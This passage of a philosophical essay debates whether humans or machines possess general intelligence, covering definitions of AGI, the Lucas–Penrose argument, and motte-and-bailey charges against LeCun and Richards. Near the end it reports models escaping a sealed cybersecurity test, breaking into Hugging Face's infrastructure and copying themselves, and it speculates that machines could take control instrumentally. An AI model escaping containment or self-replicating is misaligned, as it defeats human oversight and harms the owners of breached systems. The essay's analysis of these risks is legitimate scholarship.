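These definitions still need to specify which humans set the standard. Majumdar (2026) objects in *The Relativity of AGI* that people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and that nobody has agreed on a list of tasks or a way of combining the results. The standard also rises as human tools improve. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, humans could pass any test of superintelligence by building a superintelligence and having it take the test. To prevent this, they put AGI at roughly the level of the median person today. For superintelligence, they imagine a contest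 against tens of thousands of experts who work on one problem for ten years using the technology of 2010.

### Doing valuable work

OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had already written in 2005 that systems with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people get paid for.

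No human job requires an idea that no human can conceive, so such ideas don't matter under these definitions. The word "most" in OpenAI's Charter would allow for some gaps anyway. But humans fail the Charter's definition if it's taken literally, since they can't outperform themselves. Even the most talented person can do only a small share of the jobs in a modern economy. The Charter describes a machine that OpenAI wants to build, and it makes little sense as a test of whether people are generally intelligent.

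This definition also ties intelligence to the labour market. Calculating logarithm tables was once a career, as LeCun points out, but it stopped being economically valuable work for humans when computers took over. The task therefore no longer counts under the definition, although no human became less intelligent.

People also want things that nobody can provide yet, such as a cure for every cancer. They would still want one of these cures if it depended on an idea that humans cannot conceive. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of current and future human interest. Under that definition, being unable to conceive an idea could count against humans. So it matters a great deal whether a definition covers what humans can do or what they want done.

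### The claim that machines already qualify

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema, that language models had already achieved generality. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was general-purpose because engineers could program it for many jobs, even though it was slow and unreliable by later standards. On this view, a system can be general without being especially good at anything.

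Three years later, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026) that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They start from a common definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Erika Johnson's account for UC San Diego, they don't require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like design or superhuman ability. Humans can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus does, but this doesn't count against their general intelligence. By the same reasoning, being unable to conceive of some idea wouldn't count against it either.

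The evidence for general intelligence comes in three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation. In a Turing test in March 2025, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues don't require the third tier, because hardly any humans achieve it, and they think the best language models have reached the first two.

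Chen and colleagues deal with LeCun's position in two sentences. They call the view that even humans lack general intelligence coherent and interesting, but set it aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, identifies setting it aside as the important step. He is right, because Chen and colleagues conclude only that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too. LeCun could accept this conditional and say that neither has it.

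Most critics attacked the comparison with humans instead. The philosopher Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it anthropocentric to require a body. He argues that if moving around in the physical world involves cognitive tasks, a system that can't do them doesn't meet the definition. Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, objected to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. A table that listed a suitable reply to every possible conversation would pass any written test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. His example shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. But the table would be larger than the visible universe, so nobody could build it, and the example doesn't settle how strongly good answers suggest intelligence in systems that people can build.

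Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that engineers having trained language models to predict text is a sufficient explanation of what the models do. He says we have no such explanation for humans, so it is reasonable to credit humans with intelligence and not the models. This argument seems to imply, wrongly, that people would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained every human action by the firing of nerve cells.

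In a longer reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI and mistaking good test results for flexible ability in the real world. They describe an experiment in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when there was little evidence, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident answers.

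Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter as one source of the original meaning of AGI. But Legg and Hutter's framework scores an agent only on the reward it collects, regardless of how it works. By that standard, failing in unfamiliar situations counts against a model, but reaching answers by a different process from humans does not. Some of the evidence about such failures is already out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down reports that models had solved isolated open problems in mathematics, but Genewein and colleagues cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts generated by OpenAI's AI, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

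The critics say that machines lack something humans have, such as a body, a certain kind of mental process, or caution when the evidence is weak. They treat human intelligence as the standard, just as Chen and colleagues do, and none of these replies relies on ideas that humans cannot conceive. LeCun disagrees with both sides.

### Whether to give up the concept

The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further than LeCun and calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He finds most descriptions of AGI either circular, such as being smarter than humans in every way, or mystical, such as being able to solve any problem. He adds that no logician has said what general intelligence would consist of. He prefers to define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and he infers that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments.

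Legg and Hutter had already given the kind of precise account Pinker asks for, though one can dispute whether it's the right one. Their informal definition is also close to his, the main difference being that they consider a wide range of environments and he considers one at a time. But considering environments separately doesn't establish his conclusion. There are as many feats of strength as there are things to lift, but a weightlifter who can lift a barbell can usually lift a sofa too, because both tasks use the same muscles.

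Pinker makes an exception for "general intelligence" in the psychologist's sense, a statistic based on the fact that people who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others. He compares it to horsepower, a meaningful measure even though it doesn't explain how a car moves. The breadth of a system's abilities could likewise be a meaningful measure even if no single mechanism produces it.

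If Pinker is right, it makes no sense to ask whether an inconceivable idea would count against general intelligence, and step 3 of the argument from human limits is also meaningless.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the goal of AI research. Their alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), is the capacity to learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. LeCun co-wrote the proposal, which fits his expectation that machines will eventually equal humans in every domain.

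They judge other definitions by three tests. The goal must be feasible, the definition must be consistent (if it claims to be general, it must really be general), and there must be a way to measure progress. All seven entries in their table fail. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition and one from Morris and her co-authors as not feasible. Four more, including those of Hendrycks and his co-authors, Chollet and Hassabis, fail the consistency test. The OpenAI Charter's wording appears twice, once wrongly attributed to Morris and her co-authors, and fails for a different reason each time, though they do note that some definitions fail in several ways.

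Goldfeder and colleagues' objections to Legg and Hutter's definition are also doubtful. They argue that no finite system could be very good in every computable environment, and that the definition rewards ability rather than adaptability. But the formula gives a scale, and an agent can have a place on it without a top score. Legg and Hutter also say that intelligence seems to be the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as possible, and their agents have to find out how each environment works as they go.

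SAI itself has trouble with the third test. The speed of learning depends on what a system has to learn, so somebody still has to choose the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't defined which tasks outside the human range are useful. Their standard for tasks inside that range is also inconsistent, since their summary requires superiority at anything important that humans can do, while their formal definition requires it at any task at all.

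### Whether "general" is a matter of degree

The charge that human-centred definitions of general intelligence contradict themselves depends on reading "general" as "covering everything". On that reading, no definition could be both truly general and possible for a finite system to satisfy, because no finite system can cover everything.

People usually call something general if it covers a wide range, even if it doesn't cover everything. A general hospital treats broken legs, pneumonia and appendicitis, but it may send a patient with a rare tumour somewhere else. It is general because it treats a wider range of conditions than an eye clinic, and a larger hospital can be more general still. If intelligence is general in this sense, Hendrycks and his co-authors can call human abilities general without claiming that humans can do everything.

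Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply and answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. Believing that humans are general, they argue, may lead researchers to imitate humans and neglect useful things that humans can't do. That is a sensible reason to choose a different goal, but it doesn't show that the definition contradicts itself, only that it may be too narrow for a research programme.

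Their charge does hold against some definitions. Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies across *any* domain of tasks, given enough time and information, and describes human intelligence as the only instance available for study. If any domain is permanently closed to humans, these two statements can't both be true. Goldfeder and colleagues are also right that it would be circular to define generality by human abilities and then present human generality as a discovery.

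Even if "general" is a matter of degree, it can be hard to say which of two systems is more general. One is clearly more general if it can do everything the other can and more. But when each can do things the other can't, the ranking depends on how we combine their results. The 2014 forum post gives an example with scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence. One mind scores 10, 10 and 10, another scores 20, 20 and 5, and a third scores 100, 5 and 5. The post multiplies the scores, giving 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the third mind ranks highest even though its abilities are the most uneven. If we judged each mind by its weakest score instead, the first would rank highest, with 10 against 5 for each of the others.

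If we add a fourth kind of intelligence that depends on an idea none of these minds can conceive, they all score 0 on it. Adding up the scores still gives totals of 30, 45 and 110, but multiplying them or taking the lowest gives every mind 0. Step 2 works like these last two rules, since it lets one gap cancel out everything else. Such rules give a thermostat and Leonardo da Vinci the same score, so they can't be used to measure how widely capable a mind is.

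A single score may not be useful. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the Nature article, describes human-level intelligence as a mixed collection of abilities and suggests that the answer to whether AI has it will probably be partly yes and partly no. Majumdar argues that a system is general only relative to a set of tasks, how often each one comes up, a way of scoring them, and a budget of time and other resources. He concludes that the claim that a system is AGI is undefined until someone specifies these things.

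He also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop qualifying. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and a system succeeds at exactly 90 of 100 tasks. If one task it can do is replaced with one it can't, it scores 89% and fails, even though its abilities haven't changed. The new score describes those abilities almost as well as the old one did. This is a good reason to report how much a system can do rather than argue about whether it meets a pass mark.

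The table shows whether humans meet each definition and whether step 2 is true under that definition. Step 2 is the claim that a general intelligence would have no gaps in what it can conceive.

| Definition | Do humans meet it? | Is step 2 true? |
|---|---|---|
| Success at everything, the standard that Goldfeder and colleagues apply to "general" | No, and nothing could | Yes |
| A high Legg–Hutter score | Unknown, and nobody has set a pass mark | No, a gap only lowers the score |
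| Chollet's efficient learning | Yes, for tasks within human reach | Only if the chosen tasks require the missing idea |
| Human breadth, as in Hendrycks or Morris and their co-authors | Yes, by design | No |
| The OpenAI Charter's valuable work | No, since humans can't outperform themselves | No |
| Almost all human cognitive tasks, as in Chen and colleagues | Yes, by assumption | No |
| Pinker's view that the concept is meaningless | The question has no answer | Neither true nor false |

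## Whether limits on human thought carry over to machines

Suppose that humans fail whichever test of general intelligence we choose. According to Step 4, machines must then fail it too, but that conclusion needs a premise linking human limits to machine limits. People who make the argument might assume that every finite mind has gaps, that people can't build a mind that can conceive of more than they can, or that machines pick up human gaps from human writing.

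### Gaps that every finite mind has

If every finite mind has gaps in what it can think, then so does every machine. But gaps alone can't keep a machine from performing at the human level, because humans have them too.

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies a limit of this kind to large language models. It starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent set of mechanical rules strong enough for simple arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. The paper argues that adding a second program to check the model's answers only moves this gap to other statements. But it grants that human mathematical reasoning has the same kind of gap if that reasoning is also a finite system of rules.

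To show that machines cannot be generally intelligent, someone would have to show that every possible machine fails at something humans can do. The fact that all finite minds have gaps isn't enough, because it doesn't establish where the gaps are.

### Whether people can build what they cannot conceive

Machines may share the limits of human thought because humans design them. On this view, an engineer can't put an idea into a machine if she can't have the idea herself.

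Evolution is the obvious counterexample, since it can't conceive of anything but produced brains that can conceive of electrons. A defender could reply that engineers, unlike evolution, work from a plan, but engineers can also use procedures that search without one. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to make a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. He began with random settings for a small part of a programmable chip, kept and recombined the ones that worked best, and repeated this for thousands of generations. The final circuit worked, but Thompson couldn't fully explain how. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he disabled them.

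Programs have also long outplayed the people who wrote them. In 1959, Arthur Samuel of IBM reported that his draughts program could learn to play better than he did in eight or ten hours of practice. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program still relied on Samuel's concepts. He had given it a list of features to consider, such as how many pieces each side had, and it mostly learned how much weight to give them. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, had no such list. It started with the rules of Go and random play, and trained on games against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

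AlphaGo Zero's designers only needed to understand its learning procedure, not what it would learn about Go, so the premise is false as a general rule about builders. However, winning at Go doesn't prove that AlphaGo Zero had an idea its designers could never have.

### Whether machines inherit human concepts from human writing

The case for inheritance is stronger for language models, because people wrote most of what they learn from. In the first stage of training, a model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. If people use the word w in that place with frequency p(w), and the model gives it probability q(w), the average penalty is

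−Σ p(w) log₂ q(w), summed over all words w.

The penalty is smallest when q equals p. Suppose people finish a certain sentence with "mat" 70% of the time and "sofa" 30% of the time. A model that assigns these probabilities has an average penalty of 0.88 bits, while one that assigns 90% and 10% has an average penalty of 1.10 bits. The penalty does not depend on whether the completed sentence is true. Training rewards the model for matching what people write, so it never rewards using a concept that no person has used.

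David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, illustrated this worry in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, they wrote, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. Neither system would have had reason to arrive at quantum mechanics by imitation. Silver and Sutton conclude that machines should learn from their own experience, not that they are stuck with human concepts.

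But even imitation can require abilities that the writers lacked. Imagine a web page with lines such as "2,021,027 = 1,009 × 2,003". The author chose two prime numbers and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right is given the product first and has to find the factors to predict the rest, which is much harder. With numbers hundreds of digits long, predicting the page perfectly would take an ability that its author didn't have.

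A model can also do better than the people it imitates by ignoring their individual mistakes. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained models on chess games between weak players. Suppose such players choose the best move in some position 40% of the time and each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A model that copies these frequencies plays as badly as they do. But a setting called temperature can make it favour its likeliest move, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. With T = 0.25, the best move gets

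0.4⁴ ÷ (0.4⁴ + 6 × 0.1⁴) ≈ 0.98.

The model now plays the best move 98% of the time. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on games by players rated up to 1,000, and it reached a rating of about 1,500 at a low sampling temperature. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass those players, which the researchers attributed to less variety in its data. So the method has limits, and it works by selecting moves that people already make.

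A 2025 follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* by Natalie Abreu and colleagues, used simulated experts who each knew different facts. It distinguished three processes: removing the experts' errors, choosing the right expert for a question, and combining what several experts know to answer questions none of them could. The third comes closest to a new idea, though it still combines existing knowledge in a new way.

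Reinforcement learning changes what the model gets rewarded for. The model tries to solve a problem, and a program checks the answer, so a method can earn a reward even if no human ever wrote it down. Researchers disagree about how far this has taken models beyond what they learned from text. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training by giving them many attempts at each problem. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

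1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models solved more of the problems when given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made the models more likely to use solutions they could already produce.

A team at Nvidia reached a different conclusion the same year, after training a model for much longer on a wider variety of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the amounts of training differed. The comparison also becomes meaningless with unlimited attempts, because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability and so would eventually produce any proof by chance.

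By 2026, evidence also came from real research, including the mathematical manuscripts that Genewein and colleagues cite. If those results hold up, a model trained on human writing isn't limited to what the writers had already worked out. But a new theorem may use only familiar concepts, so proving one doesn't by itself show that a model can go beyond what people can conceive.

Machines also don't have to learn from human writing. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without using any human games. Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute and its collaborators released in 2025, learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA. It could then identify many harmful mutations, although nobody had told it which ones were harmful. Researchers looked inside the model and found that it represented features biologists already knew, such as the boundaries between the parts of a gene. This doesn't show whether it also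 represents features nobody has a concept for, because those would be much harder to recognise.

Systems that start from human text seem likely to inherit some of the limits of human thought, even if they later train by reinforcement learning. But inheriting all of those limits wouldn't show that machines cannot be generally intelligent. A machine that lacked only the concepts humans lack would still have every human concept, though it might never surpass humans in what it could conceive.

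### Limits that come from human biology

The reasons philosophers give for human limits can even support the view that machines might not share them. McGinn attributed the limits to the way humans form concepts, while Fodor and Chomsky attributed them to the particular structure of the human mind. If they are right, a mind with a different structure might lack these limits, and a machine could have different senses, kinds of memory and ways of forming concepts. There is less reason to expect a limit in a machine when it depends heavily on human biology.

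This is only a possibility. McGinn left open whether any mind could understand consciousness, and a differently built mind might never understand some things that humans can, such as what pain is like.

Machines can share human weaknesses for reasons unrelated to biology, but research on language shows that whether they do has to be tested. In 2023, Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that machine-learning systems learn languages that are impossible for humans just as easily as ones that are possible. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training small GPT-2 models on altered versions of English. Some versions scrambled the word order, and another always put a grammatical marker a fixed number of words after the verb. The models learned these languages less well than ordinary English. They had no human language faculty, yet some of their difficulties resembled those that Chomsky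 expects of humans.

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

Some arguments against human-level machines start from a supposed human strength instead. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, tried to find a gap that every machine has and human minds do not. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic works from definite assumptions by definite rules. A formal system, S, can therefore represent everything it can prove.
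2. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G, that is true exactly when S cannot prove it.
3. If S could prove G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which would contradict G. So if S is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is true.
4. A human can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, but the machine can't prove G.
5. So the human mind is not that machine, and the same reasoning applies to any other machine.

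Adding G to the machine's assumptions doesn't help, because the new system has its own Gödel sentence. Lucas considered a machine that keeps adding such sentences by a rule, but that rule is part of the machine, so Gödel's method works on the enlarged system too. For Lucas, one thing a mind can do and the machine can't would be enough to show that they are different, though he didn't claim that minds are better overall.

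The argument fails at step 4. Step 3 proves only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and S can prove that too. If S could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G. But a consistent S can't prove G, so it can't prove its own consistency either, which is Gödel's second theorem. A human can establish G, which S can't prove, only if she knows that S is consistent. If S describes her own mind, she has to know that her own reasoning will never lead to a contradiction.

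Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them. A truly inconsistent system could prove anything, whereas people don't believe just anything. He added that informal arguments can support our consistency, and that we have to assume it in order to think. But having to assume something doesn't mean we know it's true. Lucas mentioned that the natural way of thinking about sets turned out to contain a contradiction. Mathematicians had good reason to feel confident in that way of thinking before they found the contradiction.

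Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, revived the argument in two books. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out his 1994 version. Suppose a system F captures all of Penrose's reasoning. He knows he is sound, meaning that he proves only truths, so F is sound. F′, which is F plus the assumption that he is F, is then sound too. He can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove it, even though F′ is supposed to capture everything he can work out on that assumption. Penrose concludes that no such F exists.

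The philosopher David Chalmers argued that the claim that Penrose knows he is sound leads to a contradiction by itself. If so, the contradiction gives no reason to reject the idea that Penrose is a machine. Mathematicians also make mistakes. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody noticed the flaw until 1890. Penrose answered that only "unassailable" truths count, not correctable mistakes, but his critics found this standard too vague.

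The most relevant objection to Lucas comes from the philosopher Paul Benacerraf and relies on a limit on human thought. Constructing the Gödel sentence for a system requires understanding how the system works. If the human mind runs on a program too complicated for any human to understand, nobody can find its Gödel sentence. Dembski, in *Artificial Intelligence's Homunculus Problem*, rejects Lucas's argument on similar grounds, although he also doubts that AI will match humans. He points out that people find Gödel sentences for systems outside themselves, and that computers can do that too.

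Gödel himself drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems humans can never solve. Anyone who believes in permanent limits on human mathematics has accepted the second possibility, and so can't use his conclusion to establish the first. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, agrees with Gödel that the theorems alone don't show that the mind is more than a machine.

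*Provability of Consistency* (2026) makes the more radical claim that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency, in a different sense from the one expressed by the sentence in Gödel's second theorem. If this is right, machines don't even have the limit on self-knowledge that Lucas attributed to them. The standard objection to Lucas doesn't depend on this claim, because a human who can't establish her own consistency has no advantage over a machine in either case.

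Lucas also conceded that engineers might one day build something so complicated that it had a mind of its own and could answer its Gödel question. He would then say that it was no longer "a machine within the meaning of the act". So even if his argument worked, it wouldn't rule out building an artificial mind, though we couldn't call the result a machine.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

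In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue from physics and biology rather than logic. They say that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system. To build a machine with equal intelligence, engineers would have to emulate this system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour well enough. They hold that no such model of a complex system is possible, and conclude that a machine with human-level intelligence is impossible too. The second edition (2025) keeps this core argument.

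They list seven features of complex systems, including parts that change over time, energy that keeps flowing in from outside, a shifting boundary with the environment, and chaos, in which tiny differences grow quickly. If an error of one part in a billion doubles every day, it becomes as large as the quantity itself after 30 days, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion. Measuring a thousand times more precisely gives only ten more days of useful prediction.

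Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that "cannot" may mean either that nobody knows how to model complex systems or that modeling them is logically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith claim the second, and they cite the proof that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will stop. But they don't derive a contradiction, as that proof does. Their evidence is mainly the failures of known methods, along with the opinions of eminent physicists that no suitable revolution in mathematics will come. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus.

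He also denies that engineers have to copy the brain. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods, and AI researchers usually want similar results rather than the same inner workings. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said that people can fly although they still don't understand feathers. A machine doesn't have to be perfect either. A self-driving car would be safer than a human driver if it had fewer serious accidents, even if it still had some.

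Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had never demanded perfection, and that nobody can model even a foraging parrot's intelligence at any level of exactness. This answers part of the criticism. But evolution produced the parrot without such a model, so Landgrebe and Smith still have to show that engineers need one to build anything intelligent.

The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, distinguishes emulating one particular brain from emulating a brain of the same type. A weather program can't predict whether it will rain in Oslo on a given day two months from now, but it can generate two months of realistic weather. Similarly, a simulated brain might soon stop matching the person it was based on but still think as well as she does.

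He also examines how well humans cope with complex systems, noting that humans can land a spacecraft on an asteroid but can't reliably forecast the weather a month ahead. Humans don't cope if coping means doing as well as someone with adequate models of such systems. By a less demanding standard, a computer may also be able to cope without adequate models.

Landgrebe and Smith rely on one human limit, since they think human mathematics can't describe complex systems. But this is a limit on builders, and evolution and trained networks show that builders don't always need a full description of what they produce. Landgrebe and Smith credit human intelligence itself with the ability to think about any subject, which they say no computer can have. Dembski likewise quotes Descartes, who called intelligence a "universal instrument" that machines lack. LeCun denies that human intelligence is universal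 in this way, so his argument can't be added to theirs. If he is right about humans, Landgrebe and Smith lose part of the contrast they use to argue that machines can't match human intelligence.

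## Whether critics of AI retreat to a weaker claim when challenged

Some people who take AGI seriously suspect its critics of arguing unfairly. In their account, a critic tells the public the strong conclusion, that machines will never match humans, or says that worrying about superhuman AI is a confusion. When someone knowledgeable objects, the critic defends only the weak conclusion, that no finite mind can do well at every possible task. The weak conclusion is true, so the critic can defend it successfully, and then goes back to telling the public the strong one.

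The charge is about how people behave in an argument, so the only way to settle it is to check what particular people said and in what order.

### The castle and the doctrine

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this pattern after the motte-and-bailey castle in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, a 2005 attack on postmodernist philosophy. In his description, the castle had a stone tower on a mound (the motte), surrounded by pleasant land (the bailey) with a ditch around it. People lived on the land because the tower was dark and damp. When too many attackers crossed the ditch, the residents withdrew to the tower until the attackers gave up. The bailey stands for an exciting claim that is hard to defend, and the motte for a dull one that is easy to defend.

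Shackel's simplest examples are what he calls Troll's Truisms, ambiguous statements that are trivially true on one reading and exciting but false on another. He cites the title of Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann's book *The Social Construction of Reality*. The title suggests that societies make the world what it is, but Berger and Luckmann explain early on that they mean people's beliefs about the world. "There is no such thing as general intelligence" could work in the same way, meaning either that no mind can do everything or that nobody will ever build a machine that can do what humans do.

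A motte and bailey is a doctrine, a body of claims of which only some are easy to defend. Many people call it a fallacy, but Shackel later explained that this isn't strictly correct, because a fallacy is a bad argument. A doctrine like this does make fallacies tempting, and the crudest is to argue that the claims that are hard to defend (the bailey) are true because the easily defended ones (the motte) are. Anyone who argues that machines can't match humans because no finite mind is good at everything commits this fallacy.

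A motte and bailey doesn't have to involve equivocation, which is using a word in two senses when the argument needs it to keep one. Scott Alexander (2014), in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, an essay that helped popularise the term "motte and bailey", describes people who sell a quack remedy as a cure for cancer. When someone shows them that it doesn't work, they reply that patients need hope and that even a placebo can be a comfort. The sellers have switched to a different claim without changing the meaning of any word, and they will return to the first claim when the next patient arrives.

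A motte and bailey differs from an honest correction because the person later returns to the bold claim. Suppose a doctor writes a leaflet saying that a drug relieves all headaches, and a colleague shows her that it only works on migraines. If her next leaflet mentions only migraines, she has corrected her claim. If she agrees with her colleague but then reprints the old leaflet, she is using a motte and bailey, unless a new trial has given her a reason to change her mind again.

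To show that someone has made this kind of retreat, we need three things from the same speaker, in order: the bold claim, a defence of only the modest claim when challenged, and the bold claim again without any new argument. Shackel writes of "systematic vacillation", so one careless sentence isn't enough.

### LeCun on future machines

For years, LeCun has denied that general intelligence exists. In May 2022, he posted a numbered list of "obvious facts" about AI, which *Human Level AI* (2022) reproduces. Fact zero was that there is no such thing as AGI. In the next sentence, he wrote that human-level AI may be a useful goal, though even humans are specialised. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* reported both statements, so at least some readers saw the qualification along with the denial.

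The rest of LeCun's list was about how to reach human-level AI. He wrote that researchers were making some progress and that building larger systems helped, but that some fundamental concepts were missing. Since nobody knew how many, nobody could predict how long it would take. He could have deleted fact zero without changing any of this. Choe (2022), in *AGI vs. Human-Level AI*, criticised the list for leaving out evolution, the body, and the way intelligent creatures change their surroundings by making tools. These objections are also about what intelligence requires, and don't depend on whether humans count as general.

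In April 2024, The Next Web (2024) reported LeCun's view that "there is no such thing as AGI" because human intelligence is "nowhere near general". At an event in London that week, he said that even human-level AI was distant and named four obstacles: reasoning, planning, persistent memory and understanding the physical world. Humans have all four abilities, and he doubted that human-level AI was close because machines lacked them. That reason does not depend on there being ideas that humans lack.

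He has also said that machines will catch up. In a lecture at Columbia University, he said of the term AGI, "I hate that term", and called humans highly specialised. Columbia Engineering reported that he nevertheless believes human-level intelligence in machines is possible and desirable. In the closing slides of a talk at MIT, he denied that there is such a thing as AGI, but predicted that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in every domain where humans are intelligent. Such machines would meet most people's definition of AGI, and his prediction is the opposite of the strong conclusion.

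The other possible bold claim is that worrying about superhuman AI is confused. LeCun does dismiss the people he calls "doomers". According to The Decoder, he did so in December 2025 on the grounds that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. He has also argued that people would stay at the top of the food chain even if AI became far more capable than them. Both arguments can be disputed. For example, a machine with no wish to dominate might still take control because control helps it reach some other goal. But both arguments allow for machines that are more capable than humans, so LeCun isn't using human limits to show that such machines are impossible.

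He also has a separate reason to doubt language models. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reports that he considers current models unintelligent because real intelligence means solving a new problem without having trained for it. He cited a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." This fits awkwardly with his view that humans are narrow. By that standard, a species of hunter-gatherers that went on to build airliners has a lot of intelligence, as Hassabis pointed out in their exchange.

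The best evidence that LeCun retreats to a weaker claim when challenged is how much his wording varies. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, quoted in *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, he said only that "AGI" was "kind of a misnomer" and that Meta preferred "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI. By December, he was dismissing the whole concept as senseless, but when Hassabis objected, he said the dispute was largely about vocabulary.

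This looks a little like a motte-and-bailey argument. However, he used the mildest wording in a prepared talk, where he was explaining a name rather than answering a critic. He also stood by the claim that humans are specialised after Hassabis attacked it, and defended it at length in a 2026 paper with Goldfeder and others.

LeCun is not guilty of the main charge, since he has repeatedly denied the strong conclusion he is accused of covertly defending. He does exaggerate, because a concept with a bad name still makes sense. Listeners who hear only the slogan may well conclude that machines will never equal humans, but LeCun usually corrects that impression himself, sometimes in the next sentence.

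### Richards on runaway AI

Blake Richards started from the modest claim, which he based on the no-free-lunch theorems, and moved towards a bolder one. He told Michaël Trazzi that he was "less concerned about the singularity", a runaway process in which AI systems build ever more intelligent successors, because an AI that was better at programming wouldn't necessarily be better at anything else. He applied the same reasoning to the fear that an AI might escape human control. He thought it would have to know how to manipulate people to escape, and an AI that was good at programming probably wouldn't know how.

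If Richards had deduced all this from the theorems, he would have been arguing from the motte to the bailey, because the theorems can't show whether skill at programming goes together with skill at manipulation. Trazzi's summary can easily give the impression that Richards did so, because it puts the impossibility of AGI right next to his lack of concern.

In the interview itself, though, he admitted before anyone pressed him how little the theorems prove. He also said he would accept that size was enough if systems kept getting larger, without changes to their design or training data, and people could no longer find weird behaviour in them however hard they tried. That is a high standard, since anyone who looks hard enough can find silly behaviour in humans too. Still, he told his critics how to refute him, which people who retreat to a weaker claim when challenged don't usually do.

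Richards's prediction about control has not held up well. A system doesn't need to manipulate anyone if it can break into computers that nobody is watching closely and run copies of itself there. Riemer and Peter (2026) recount in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped from a sealed environment during a cybersecurity test. They reached the open internet and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing their ability to attack computers, so it isn't surprising that they were good at it. The incident shows that a machine can get past human controls with technical skill alone, though not that these models could manipulate people. Richards may have underestimated the danger, but he didn't hide a bold claim behind a modest one.

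### Smith-Ruiu's revision

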